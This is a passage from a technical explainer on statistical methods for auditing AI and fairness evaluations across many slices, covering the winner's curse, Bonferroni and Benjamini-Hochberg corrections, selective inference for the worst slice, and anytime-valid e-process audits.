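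The Amharic result from the first section, where German became the worst language, is an error in the other direction. Amharic improved significantly, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 10.1 points, but the highest error rate across languages fell by less, and that fall was not significant. Under the rewritten prompt, the share of toxic Amharic comments that the model missed fell from 40% to 15%, although its false alarm rate rose from 16% to 29%. The highest error rate can never fall by more than the error rate of the group that started worst, because the new highest rate is at least as high as that group's new rate.

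The choice of figure can also change which prompt looks best. Another prompt improved the Amharic result by 5.5 points instead of 6.1, but improved the maximum by 3.4 instead of 2.4, so it looks better only when prompts are compared by the maximum. Following the group that was initially worst can overstate the gain, since that group may have looked bad partly by chance. The effect is small here because Marchenko and Somov had named Amharic as the likely worst language before collecting the data. They estimate that it accounts for less than a twentieth of the gain.

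Four prompts significantly improved the initially worst group, two on Amharic and two on a MultiNLI genre. None of these gains held on either of two other models, and some became significant losses. Selection noise could explain a gain shrinking to zero but not reversing, so the prompts were probably fitted to the first model's errors.

### Subtracting the noise

Fairness audits often summarize differences between groups in one number, such as the gap between the best and worst group, or the variance across groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six such measures in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* and found, by proof or simulation, that all of them exaggerate the true differences. For the variance they give the exact amount. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the sampling variance of the result for group $k$, then

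$$\mathrm{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2$$

The correction subtracts an estimate of the last term and sets the result to zero if it is negative. For failure rates, the estimate of $\sigma_k^2$ is $\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)/n_k$.

In the running example, the observed failure rates have a variance of 0.00101 across slices, or a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. The estimated sampling variance is 0.00093. Subtracting it leaves a standard deviation of 0.9 points between the true failure rates. With only twenty tests per slice, the estimate of sampling variance is slightly too low. Dividing by 19 instead of 20 corrects this and reduces the 0.9 points to 0.6. So more than nine-tenths of the observed variance is probably sampling noise.

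That helps show how much the slices differ overall, but it can't rule out a single bad slice. If the system fails 8% of the time on forged prescriptions and 2% of the time on each of the other 99 topics, the true standard deviation across slices is also 0.6 percentage points.

A bootstrap interval for the corrected variance can miss the true value because the bootstrap resamples results that already contain sampling noise and adds a second layer, nearly doubling the noise variance. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with the same true performance in every group, so the true variance between groups was zero. The 95% bootstrap intervals never contained zero, even with the corrected estimator. Subtracting both layers of noise raised coverage to 99.7%, and coverage was about 95% when the groups truly differed.

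The next test used a classifier that predicts from census data who earns more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the share of high earners it correctly identified appeared to differ clearly by race and by age. With both layers subtracted, the intervals for these differences included zero.

Taking the worst result across groups can also make a sound procedure look faulty. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studied image classifiers that return a set of possible labels and should miss the correct one at most 10% of the time. Each of four groups was calibrated separately, which guarantees that every group meets this limit on average. The mean miss rate across groups was 9.8%, but the worst group's miss rate averaged 11.6% to 14.4%, depending on the setting.

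In a simulation of a procedure that meets the guarantee exactly, with the same group sizes, the worst group missed 13.0% of labels on one dataset and 11.5% on the other, compared with 13.4% and 12.0% in the real experiments. Nearly all of the apparent shortfall therefore came from reporting the worst of four noisy results. With separate calibration, no group was the worst in more than 41% of evaluations, which also suggests noise. When all groups shared one threshold, which leaves some groups with truly higher miss rates, the same group was the worst in 85% to 100% of evaluations of an ordinary classifier.

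The bias of the maximum is harder to subtract than the bias of the variance, because it depends on how close together the unknown true rates are. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate it by resampling in *SOTA or Luck?*, a study of AI leaderboards. They draw a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, rank the models on it, and measure how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale the excess down to the full number of tasks. The set has to be smaller than the benchmark so that sampling noise outweighs the gaps between nearly tied models, which may themselves be due to luck.

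On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, the two tied leaders' scores were overstated by an estimated 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that. Across fourteen benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues also ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The bias for nearly tied models shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it requires four times as many tasks.

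This method would work poorly on the running example. The example's 67 clean slices stay clean in every resample, so the correction doesn't account for the chance of one of them coming out worst.

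## When does a bound on the worst slice need a correction for multiple comparisons?

A lower bound on the worst slice's failure rate needs a correction for multiple comparisons, and so does the claim that a particular slice is bad. A tester who computes a hundred 95% bounds should expect up to five of them to be wrong, and the correction makes every bound more cautious so that errors stay rare across the whole set. An upper bound on the worst slice doesn't need a correction. As long as the tester fixed the list of slices before seeing any results, the largest of the hundred ordinary upper bounds is already a valid 95% upper bound on the true worst failure rate.

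### Why the upper bound is already valid

Let $w$ be the true worst slice and $U_k$ the ordinary 95% upper bound for slice $k$. The tester doesn't know which slice $w$ is, but its identity doesn't depend on the test results. So $U_w$ is an ordinary bound for one fixed slice, and it holds 95% of the time. The largest of the hundred bounds is at least as high as $U_w$, so

$$P\big(\max_k U_k \ge p_w\big) \;\ge\; P(U_w \ge p_w) \;\ge\; 0.95$$

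In the running example, the largest upper bound is 34.4%, for the slice with three failures. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that no slice on the list fails more than 34.4% of the time. The most common correction, Bonferroni's, would needlessly raise this bound to 53%.

The argument comes from product inspection. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considered an upholstery fabric that has to meet nine standards, including strength, colorfastness and fire resistance. The inspector tests each one at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. A fabric that violates a standard can be accepted only if it passes the test for that standard, which happens at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The 5% limit holds even if the nine results are correlated in unknown ways.

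Additional bad slices make a false all-clear less likely. Berger shows that a false all-clear is most likely when a product just misses one standard and does very well on all the others. If one slice fails 13.9% of the time and the other ninety-nine never fail, the test shows no failures 5% of the time. If all hundred fail at that rate, the chance falls to $0.05^{100}$. So after a test with no failures, the upper bound on the worst slice's failure rate is 13.9%, the same as for a single slice.

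The number of slices still matters, because a low bound is harder to get when there are more of them. To show that no slice fails more than 30% of the time, a developer needs every slice to have at most two failures in twenty tests. A system that fails only 2% of the time on every slice would meet that requirement in just 49% of evaluations. To show that no slice fails more than 15% of the time, the system would have to pass all 2,000 tests, which it would almost never do.

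Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, warn that intersection-union tests often have poor power, meaning they often fail to approve a product that meets every standard. They construct more powerful tests for two standards, but under these tests a product with two middling results can pass and then fail if one result improves. Among tests without that defect, the intersection-union test is the most powerful under certain conditions.

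Very small slices can greatly raise the bound on the worst slice. A slice with five tests and no failures has an upper bound of 45% on its failure rate, so including it makes the bound on the worst slice at least 45%. A tester could lower the bound by leaving that slice out, but the bound would no longer cover that slice.

### Why the lower bound is not

The ordinary 95% lower bound for three failures in twenty tests is 4.2%, but when applied to the worst-looking slice, this bound can be wrong about half the time. Suppose every slice truly fails 2% of the time. Some slice will still show three or more failures in 51% of evaluations, and each time the bound will falsely imply that the worst slice fails at least 4.2% of the time.

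Taking the largest value made the upper bound safer, but it makes the lower bound less safe, because chance error in one slice is enough to push it too high. A test that counts as positive if any single result is positive is called a union-intersection test. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger warned against confusing these with intersection-union tests, because if each test within a union-intersection test has a 5% error rate, the overall error rate is higher than 5%.

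Bonferroni's correction divides the permitted error equally among the slices. The chance that at least one of a hundred bounds is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate error rates, so each bound gets an error rate of $0.05/100 = 0.0005$. This lowers the bound for the slice with three failures from 4.2% to about 0.8%.

The true worst slice has a better lower bound. Its failure rate is at least the average, and 40 failures in 2,000 tests put the average above 1.5% with 95% confidence. So the worst slice fails at least 1.5% of the time, though we can't say which slice it is. For the slice with three failures, the tester can claim a lower bound of only 0.8%.

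*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of auditing small groups, one on each side of this divide. An optimist presumes that a model is acceptable until the data show that some group falls below the standard, while a pessimist presumes that it is unacceptable until the data show that every group meets it. With exact bounds and a limit of 10%, the running example satisfies the optimist, since no slice's lower bound is above 10%. It doesn't satisfy the pessimist, since even a slice with no failures has an upper bound of 13.9%. The paper leaves multiple testing out of both formulas. By Berger's argument, that is safe for the pessimist, but the optimist needs a correction. This matters a lot in the paper's setting, where six attributes give 2,592 possible groups.

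### A separate statement for every slice

Evaluators often want to publish a bound for each slice, or a list of the slices that passed. Berger's rule only lets them approve all the slices or none, so it doesn't justify a partial list. If a hundred slices each failed 14% of the time, about five would show no failures in testing by chance, and a list of slices "below 13.9%" would wrongly include all five.

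Simultaneous bounds solve this. The table compares the ordinary bounds with Bonferroni's for a hundred slices. In the last column, all hundred upper bounds hold at the same time at least 95% of the time.

| Failures in 20 | Ordinary lower | Ordinary upper | Bonferroni lower | Bonferroni upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 13.9% | 0% | 31.6% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 40.2% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 28.3% | 0.2% | 47.1% |
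| 3 | 4.2% | 34.4% | 0.8% | 53.2% |

The uncorrected bound on the worst slice is often better even here, because it covers every other slice too. After a clean test, Bonferroni gives each slice a bound of 31.6%, while the worst-slice bound puts all of them below 13.9%. In the running example, the worst-slice bound is 34.4%, so Bonferroni's bounds are less than three points lower on the clean slices and higher on the other thirty-three. Separate bounds become worthwhile when one slice does very badly, because that slice raises the worst-slice bound that applies to all the others. The tester has to choose the method before the test, since picking the lower bound afterwards would be another kind of selection.

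If the slices are independent, the Šidák correction replaces the sum of the error rates with the exact probability of at least one error. This lowers the bound for a clean slice from 31.6% to 31.5%, so Bonferroni is only slightly looser in that case.

To flag bad slices, the tester can compute a p-value for each one, which is the chance of a result at least this bad if the slice's failure rate were exactly the tolerated rate. If that rate is 2%, three failures in twenty tests give a p-value of 0.007, and four give 0.0006. With the Bonferroni correction, the tester flags a slice only if its p-value is at most 0.0005, which takes at least five failures.

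For 100 slices, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next smallest with 0.05/99, and so on, flagging slices until a p-value exceeds its cutoff. It keeps the chance of even one false flag to at most 5%, as Bonferroni does, and never flags fewer slices than Bonferroni. But it helps little when only a few slices are bad, because after ten flags the cutoff has risen only from 0.00050 to 0.00056.

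The Benjamini-Hochberg method has the looser goal of limiting the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false. It finds the largest rank $i$ at which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05 \times i/100$, and flags every slice up to that rank. In the running example it flags nothing. If two slices had four failures each, it would flag both, because their p-values of 0.0006 are below $0.05 \times 2/100 = 0.001$. Bonferroni and Holm would flag neither. The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so any one flagged slice may have more than a 5% chance of being a false alarm.

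*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the looser standard for flagging groups and the strict one for certifying them, because wrongly certifying a group does more harm than wrongly flagging it. It proves that the Benjamini-Hochberg method works in large samples if the groups don't overlap or if each outcome is yes or no. In an experiment with census data, the share of flags that were false stayed well below the permitted 10% at every sample size.

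They then audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, on records of 6,781 people. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age whose false positive rate was at least five points above the average, while limiting the false discovery rate to 10%. Earlier work had found a disparity for African-American defendants. They traced it mainly to younger African-American defendants, and they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, whatever their race.

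### Resampling the largest error

Bonferroni is too cautious when slices overlap, because their errors then tend to occur together. A prompt about forged prescriptions written in Amharic counts toward both a topic and a language, so a few unlucky prompts can raise both results. A bootstrap can account for this overlap. The tester redraws the whole data set with replacement many times, each time recording how far each slice's result moves and keeping only the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these largest movements is a margin that covers all slices together.

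Cherian and Candès found that, in the basic version, the results of small groups vary too much for the bootstrap to estimate the largest error reliably, and that the smallest groups determine the margin every group receives. They first weighted each group's error by the square of its share of the data, which made the method valid but the bounds useless for all but the largest groups. Their final version rescales the errors so that the margin grows as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as a group's size $n$ shrinks, like an ordinary error bar. Below a chosen size (1% of the data in their experiments), the margin grows faster, quadrupling each time the group's size halves.

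In one experiment, Cherian and Candès used 4,000 data points to test a model whose predicted ranges should contain the correct value 90% of the time. They simultaneously bounded the miss rate over 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input, which had a total range of 5. With 95% confidence, the miss rate was at most 19.8% in every interval of length 1 and at most 17.0% in every interval of length 2.

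Another experiment compared the bounds with known true errors on 55 overlapping intervals, repeating each setting 200 times. All the bounds should have been correct at the same time in 90% of the repetitions. Power is the share of intervals the method could certify, out of those whose true error was below the limit.

| Data points | All bounds correct, first version | All bounds correct, rescaled | Power, first version | Power, rescaled |
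|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 84% | 4% | 15% |
| 200 | 83% | 81% | 8% | 27% |
| 400 | 86% | 84.5% | 15% | 43% |
| 800 | 89.5% | 88.5% | 26% | 61% |
| 1,600 | 90.5% | 88% | 38% | 74% |

Rescaling roughly doubled or tripled the power, but with a few hundred data points the bounds failed more often than their nominal error rate. The measured error was also continuous. Rare failures are harder to handle, because when a slice has no observed failures, a bootstrap estimates its failure rate as zero with no uncertainty.

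In the running example, redrawing twenty results within each slice gives a margin of ten percentage points for the basic version. A slice with no failures would then have a simultaneous upper bound of 10%, which is too low, because the bound for a single slice chosen in advance is already 13.9%. If all hundred slices had no failures, the margin would be zero. For slices this small, exact binomial bounds with Bonferroni's correction are safer.

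### Bounds for the slice that came out worst

Sometimes the tester needs an interval only for the slice that looked worst, not a statement about all hundred. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates two errors in the observed figure. In the earlier scenario, the observed 15% is 13 points above the true rate for tax fraud, the slice that looked worst, and 7 points above the true rate for forged prescriptions, the slice that was actually worst. The 6-point difference between those true rates is called the regret. A correction that removes one error can leave the other, and no method was best for every goal in the paper's simulations.

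Bonferroni's interval for the selected slice is valid but wider than necessary. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* that such methods keep the interval centered on an exaggerated estimate and widen it to cover the true value. In one of their settings, where the winner was chosen partly at random, even the narrowest possible interval of this kind was wider on average than an alternative that accounted for the selection.

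Conditional inference is one way to do that. It asks how likely the observed result would be given that this slice came out worst. With normally distributed errors, the result must lie above the runner-up's, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below that point cut off. When the lead is large, the cut hardly matters. When the lead is tiny, a true rate far below the runner-up's explains the data about as well as a high one, because a slice with a very low rate could only have come out worst by a narrow margin. These are the resulting 95% lower bounds:

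| Lead over the runner-up | Lower bound lies below the observed result by |
|---|---|
| 3 standard errors | 1.7 standard errors |
| 1 standard error | 3.2 standard errors |
| 0.1 standard errors | about 30 standard errors |

The ordinary bound lies 1.6 standard errors below the result. Close leads are common enough that the average length of a conditional interval can be infinite. Kivaranovic and Leeb's *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (2018) shows when this happens for regression models, and in its simulations the average length was typically infinite. Such intervals can still be short most of the time, because rare, enormous ones are enough to make the average infinite.

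With counts as small as those in the running example, conditioning on selection reduces the lower bound to zero. The observed worst slice has three failures and the runners-up have two, so three is the fewest failures it could have had and still been selected as the sole worst, which leaves no evidence for a higher bound.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, fix the length problem with a hybrid method. The tester first spends a small part of the permitted error, $\beta$, on simultaneous bounds for all slices. The conditional calculation then assumes that these bounds hold, so the final interval can't extend beyond them. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives the arithmetic. If the simultaneous bounds hold with probability at least $1-\beta$, and the second interval is correct with probability $(1-\alpha)/(1-\beta)$ whenever they do, then

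$$(1-\beta)\times\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta} = 1-\alpha$$

With a hundred independent slices, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 0.5\%$, the lower end can be at most 3.9 standard errors below the observed result, instead of thirty. But the method requires that the errors be close to normal and that their correlations be known or possible to estimate. Berman and colleagues also found its intervals too conservative in their simulations.

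Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose the zoom correction, which doesn't condition on the selection. It keeps a simultaneous guarantee for all slices but spends most of the permitted error on the serious contenders:

1. Imagine a complete set of true failure rates, one per slice. For each slice, note the gap between its rate and the highest rate in the set.
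2. Draw a range around each rate. It extends a distance $r$ on either side, or half the slice's gap if that is larger. A slice far below the highest rate gets such a wide range that its result will almost never fall outside it.
3. Make $r$ as small as possible while keeping the chance that any result falls outside its range at or below 5%.
4. Keep the imagined set if every observed result falls inside its range. Otherwise discard it.
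5. Repeat this for every possible set. The interval for the observed worst slice runs from the lowest to the highest rate it has in the sets that remain.

The set of true rates survives step 4 at least 95% of the time, which makes the interval valid. Searching every possible set would be impossible, but Zrnic and Fithian prove that for each candidate rate of the observed worst slice, it is enough to check one set, in which the other slices' rates are as close to the candidate as the data allow. Let $S(r)$ be the chance that a result misses its true rate by more than $r$, and $g_j$ the observed gap between the worst slice and slice $j$. The distance $r$ from the observed result down to the lower end then solves

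$$0.05 = \sum_{j} S\!\left(\max\left\{r,\ \frac{g_j - r}{3}\right\}\right)$$

This version holds regardless of how the results depend on each other. If all hundred slices are close together, every term equals $S(r)$, and solving $100\,S(r) = 0.05$ gives the Bonferroni interval. If one slice is far above the rest, the other ninety-nine terms are nearly zero, and the equation reduces to $S(r) = 0.05$, which gives the ordinary interval.

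The zoom correction nearly disappears only when the worst slice has a very large lead over the others. Suppose errors are normal and the other ninety-nine slices all lie equally far behind. The lower end of the interval stays at Bonferroni's 3.5 standard errors from the observed result until the lead reaches about 14 standard errors. At a lead of 15 standard errors, that distance is 1.97, almost the ordinary 1.96. The upper end starts to move closer at a lead of about 7 standard errors, since the observed worst result is more likely to be too high than too low. In the running example, with twenty tests and an observed rate of 15%, one standard error is 8 percentage points, so a lead of 14 standard errors would exceed 100 points. The zoom correction therefore can't improve on Bonferroni's lower bound in that example.

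The method is more useful on large benchmarks. The same interval covers the true maximum, and the method can list the candidates that might be the true winner. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of language models, Zrnic and Fithian narrowed the possible leaders from nine models to six by win rate, and from two to one by a score that accounts for each opponent's strength. Their earlier method, in *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), first uses part of the error allowance to rule out weak candidates, so its interval never quite matches the ordinary one. When errors are normal with known correlations, they consider the hybrid method usually the most powerful, except when many candidates are clearly weaker.

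The zoom and hybrid methods guarantee 95% coverage on average over all the slices that might have come out worst, so their coverage could be higher when one slice is selected and lower when another is. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about one selected candidate needs the right coverage in the cases where that candidate is selected. In the paper's simulation, the zoom correction's coverage in those cases was too low. Standard conditional intervals had the right coverage but were about six times as long as the paper's own intervals.

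Their own method adds a little randomness to the choice of winner, so the highest result is the most likely choice but close competitors also have a chance. Because the results no longer fully determine the selection, more of the information in them is left for the estimate. The drawback for an audit is that the reported slice might not be the one with the most observed failures.

### Do corrections hide rare harms?

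When the goal is to find dangerous behavior, one possible objection to correcting is that it reduces false alarms but misses more bad slices. Suppose the forged-prescription slice has a true failure rate of 8% and is tested against a 2% tolerance with twenty examples. An uncorrected test, which requires three failures, flags the slice 21% of the time. Bonferroni requires five failures, which lowers that to 1.8%. For a slice that fails 20% of the time, the correction lowers the detection rate from 79% to 37%. Benjamini-Hochberg helps when many slices are bad, but when only one is, its cutoff is the same as Bonferroni's.

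The objection holds when the goal is to search for bad slices. If every slice fails 2% of the time, the uncorrected rule raises fewer than one false alarm per evaluation on average, and someone can check any that occur. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, treat screening for a violation and certifying one as separate tasks. In large samples, with their simulation settings, their most sensitive screening rule raises an alarm 12.6% of the time for a group exactly at the tolerated limit, instead of the usual 5%. They accept the extra false alarms to miss fewer violations, and warn against reading such an alarm as formal proof of a violation.

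Only a claim about a slice chosen by searching the results needs the correction, and testing the chosen slices on new prompts makes the correction much smaller. Suppose the tester takes the six slices with two or more failures and runs 100 new prompts on each. Bonferroni now divides the allowed error rate by six instead of a hundred, and seven failures in a slice's 100 new tests are enough to show that it fails more than 2% of the time. The forged prescriptions slice would have a 48% chance of reaching the second round and, once there, a 70% chance of meeting that threshold, or about 34% overall. If the tester instead spread the same 600 tests evenly over all hundred slices and corrected for all of them, the chance would be only 5%.

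## What if the slices are chosen while testing is under way?

Corrections for multiple comparisons need a list of slices fixed before the tester sees any results, but many testers work without one. After two failures on forged prescriptions, a tester might try forged sick notes, then sick notes in Amharic, and stop when they find a slice with many failures. Neither Bonferroni nor the zoom correction can correct for this search, because nobody knows which slices the tester would have tried if the results had been different.

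In the extreme case, someone could define a slice after the test as "the 40 prompts that failed", and its failure rate would be 100%. Automated search tools do a milder version of this. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, ran one such tool on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 115 questions about documents. The model got about half of them wrong, but the tool found a slice with a 93% error rate, defined by shorter documents, questions that shared many words with the document, and few named entities. Other tools choose which examples to label next in order to uncover groups of related errors. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this approach on toxicity classification.

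Stopping early causes errors even with a single slice. Suppose a slice fails exactly 10% of the time, the most the tester tolerates. One significance test after twenty prompts would raise a false alarm 4% of the time. If the tester instead recomputes the p-value after every prompt and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is 9% within twenty prompts and approaches 100% as testing continues.

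### Search on one part, measure on another

The simplest remedy is to split the data. The tester searches one part in any way they like, writes down the definition of the suspicious slice, and then measures its failure rate on the other part. The measured rate is unbiased no matter how many slices the tester searched. But if the tester uses the results to adjust the slice, the second part becomes part of the search, and an unbiased estimate for the adjusted slice requires new data.

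Repantis and colleagues tried this with 34 properties of the document questions. In the search data, questions with few named entities had an error rate 36 percentage points higher than the rest. In the held-out data, the difference was 5 points. They also shuffled the errors at random, so any pattern would be due to chance. With 41 properties, their search found at least one pattern in 23% of the shuffled data sets. Requiring a difference of at least ten points in the same direction on held-out data reduced that rate to 8.5%. The rate didn't fall further because differences of ten points often arise by chance in samples this small.

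When data are few, splitting them between searching for a bad slice and checking it makes the slice hard to confirm. In simulations with 80 questions for searching and 80 for checking, the error rate outside the bad slice was 40%. When the rate inside was 15 percentage points higher, the procedure confirmed the slice only 9% of the time. The difference had to reach 36 or 37 points for the slice to be confirmed about 80% of the time.

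The running example has even less data per slice. Suppose again that forged prescriptions fail 8% of the time and the other 99 topics 2%. A tester who searches with ten tests per topic will pick forged prescriptions as the worst topic 11% of the time. Showing that it fails more than 2% of the time then takes at least two failures in the other ten tests, and the chance of that is 19%. Overall, the tester succeeds in about 2% of evaluations, no better than Bonferroni with all twenty tests. If the other ten tests produce no failures, the upper bound on that topic's failure rate is 26%, compared with 13.9% for twenty tests without a failure.

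Fresh tests are much better if the tester can run them. After a search that uses all twenty tests per topic, running 100 new prompts on only the worst-looking topic has a 16% chance of success, compared with about 34% for the earlier plan of retesting six topics.

### Betting against the model

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however the tester chooses cases and decides when to stop, so the tester can use every result both to search for bad slices and to measure them. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to audits in which neither the slices nor the number of tests is fixed in advance.

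The auditor tries to refute a claim called the model's null. In terms of failure rates, the null states that no slice making up at least a chosen share of all inputs, such as 5%, fails more often than a chosen threshold. This covers every slice of at least that size, including those nobody has thought of yet, so the auditor doesn't need to correct for the number of slices considered.

At each step the auditor picks a slice, draws a random prompt from it and records the result. The evidence starts at 1. After each test, the auditor multiplies it by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under a suspected failure rate $a$ divided by its probability under the tolerated rate $f$:

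$$\text{after a failure: } \times\frac{a}{f} \qquad\qquad \text{after a pass: } \times\frac{1-a}{1-f}$$

With a tolerated rate of 10% and a suspected rate of 40%, each failure multiplies the evidence by 4 and each pass by 2/3. Four failures in ten tests give

$$4^4 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6 \approx 22.5$$

This is above 20, the threshold for a 5% error rate, so the auditor can stop and reject the claim that the model has no bad slice. Three failures within the first five tests, or five within the first fourteen, would also be enough.

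The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on failures. If the chosen slice fails exactly 10% of the time, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times \frac{2}{3} = 1$, and if it fails less often, the average is below 1. So as long as the model's null is true, no way of choosing slices makes the bets profitable on average. Stopping at a clever moment doesn't help either, by a result called the optional stopping theorem, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) sets out. Now suppose the auditor stops as soon as the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$. The average evidence at that point is at most 1, so

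$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \times P(\text{evidence ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \;\le\; 1$$

and the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. This is Ville's inequality. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the evidence reaches 20 in at most 5% of audits of a model without bad slices, even if the auditor goes on forever.

This freedom weakens the evidence. For a slice chosen in advance and tested exactly ten times, four failures would give a p-value of 0.013, much stronger evidence than the 1 in 22 from the e-process. An auditor who commits to a maximum number of tests can recover some of that strength. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) points out that the $1/\alpha$ threshold can be crude, and that a fixed maximum allows a lower one. In this example, a threshold of 20 gives a false alarm rate of only 2.4% within twenty tests. Lowering the threshold to 11 would still keep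 the rate below 5%, and three failures in seven tests would then be enough to reach it. But the 5% guarantee could fail if the auditor used the lower threshold and continued past twenty tests.

How fast the evidence grows depends on the true failure rate and on how well the auditor guessed it. If the slice fails 40% of the time, a typical audit passes the threshold after about ten tests. If it fails 20% of the time, twice the tolerated rate, the evidence typically shrinks, because the auditor bet on a much higher rate. Rare failures also take more tests to confirm. For forged prescriptions, with a suspected rate of 8% and a tolerated rate of 2%, an auditor who guessed both the topic and its failure rate correctly would still typically need about 57 tests.

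Zhou and colleagues offer two improvements. The first is to estimate the suspected rate from earlier results and update it before each test, which is valid because the auditor still fixes each bet before seeing the next result. The second is to split the stake among several possible starting times. This helps when the auditor needs time to find a bad slice, because early passes use up most of the stake in the simple version. After ten passes in a row, the simple version needs six straight failures to reach 20, while four are enough if the auditor splits the stake equally among twenty starting times.

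### What passing the audit proves

A model can trigger no alarm either because it has no bad slice or because the auditor looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second claim, that within a budget of $m$ tests this auditor will find slices that fail too often and keep testing such slices from then on. Rejecting this claim, called the auditor's null, means the model has passed this particular audit.

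They prove that no valid method can do this usefully before test $m$, since the auditor might still find a bad slice. From then on, the auditor bets on passes instead of failures. With a tolerated rate of 10% and a suspected rate of 2%, each pass multiplies the evidence by 1.09 and each failure by 0.2, so the evidence exceeds 20 after 36 straight passes. The two bets don't need a Bonferroni correction, because their claims can't both be true.

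Passing an audit is evidence about all slices only if the auditor is good at finding bad ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that if an auditor's choices converge on a bad slice whenever one exists, passing the audit becomes equivalent to having no bad slice as the budget grows without limit. Because this result concerns an unlimited budget, it offers little reassurance for a budget of 40 tests.

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. The tolerated failure rate was 15%, and in the worst setting the model failed 60% to 75% of chemistry questions. In the best case, where the auditor knew where the failures were, 15 to 25 tests were enough to reach a conclusion, which is why the paper can report conclusions from about 20 observations. More realistic auditors had to learn from the question texts which ones the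 model was likely to fail. They needed more tests, but they found the bad slice far more often than auditors with a plan fixed in advance. Models with a real weakness frequently passed the fixed-plan audits. When there was no bad slice, none of the methods raised a false alarm.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system disagreed with human annotators 12% of the time overall, but 42% in its worst category. Eleven of the 28 categories exceeded the tolerated rate of 17%. The learning auditor didn't have the failure rates, but it concentrated its tests on the bad categories. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

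Kaur gives a way to measure an auditor's strength. Suppose an attack procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the procedure also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failed attack cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a failed attack informative.

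The guarantee also requires random draws from the chosen slice. A red-teamer who writes the nastiest prompt they can think of isn't drawing at random from a slice that makes up 5% of real use. Zhou and colleagues warn that when the auditor generates the test cases, a detected slice may be smaller than the stated size, and a clean result applies only to the kinds of input the generator produces.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

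An audit of this kind can show that a bad slice exists without estimating how bad the worst one is. For an estimate, the tester can keep the idea of a minimum size and ask for the highest failure rate in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $s$ of the data. In their work on worst-case subpopulations, Li and colleagues let the tester choose the attributes $Z$ that may define a subpopulation, such as age, language or topic. If $\mu(Z)$ is the failure rate for cases with attributes $Z$, the worst rate is

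$$W_s = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{s}\,\mathrm{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

$W_s$ is the average failure rate over the share $s$ of cases with the highest failure rates. Its name in finance is conditional value at risk. If the system fails on 8% of cases about forged prescriptions and 2% of cases about each of 99 other equally common topics, then $W_s$ is 8% for a share of 1% and 3.2% for a share of 5%. The tester can also fix an acceptable failure rate and find the smallest share whose average is within it. In this example, a limit of 4% gives a share of 3%.

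Applying the formula directly to observed results brings back the winner's curse. In the running example, the five worst topics have an average observed failure rate of 11%. Sorting individual tests is worse. The worst 100 of the 2,000 tests (5%) include all 40 failures, so their failure rate is 40%, even if every topic truly fails 2% of the time. *SHARP* (2026) uses a related measure for language models, the average risk score over the worst 5% of prompts. That average also depends on how much of each prompt's score is noise.

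Li and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data:

1. Train a model on one part to predict the failure rate from the attributes.
2. Use it to pick out the worst share $s$ of the other part, and average their predicted failure rates.
3. Correct that average by the difference between actual and predicted failures among the selected cases.
4. Swap the parts, repeat, and average the results.

An earlier version by Li and colleagues left out the correction, so prediction errors carried directly into the estimate. With the correction, the estimate is roughly the actual failure rate of the held-out cases that the model ranked worst. If the model ranks the cases badly, the estimate will tend to be too low, for the same reason that retesting the observed worst slice underestimates the true worst.

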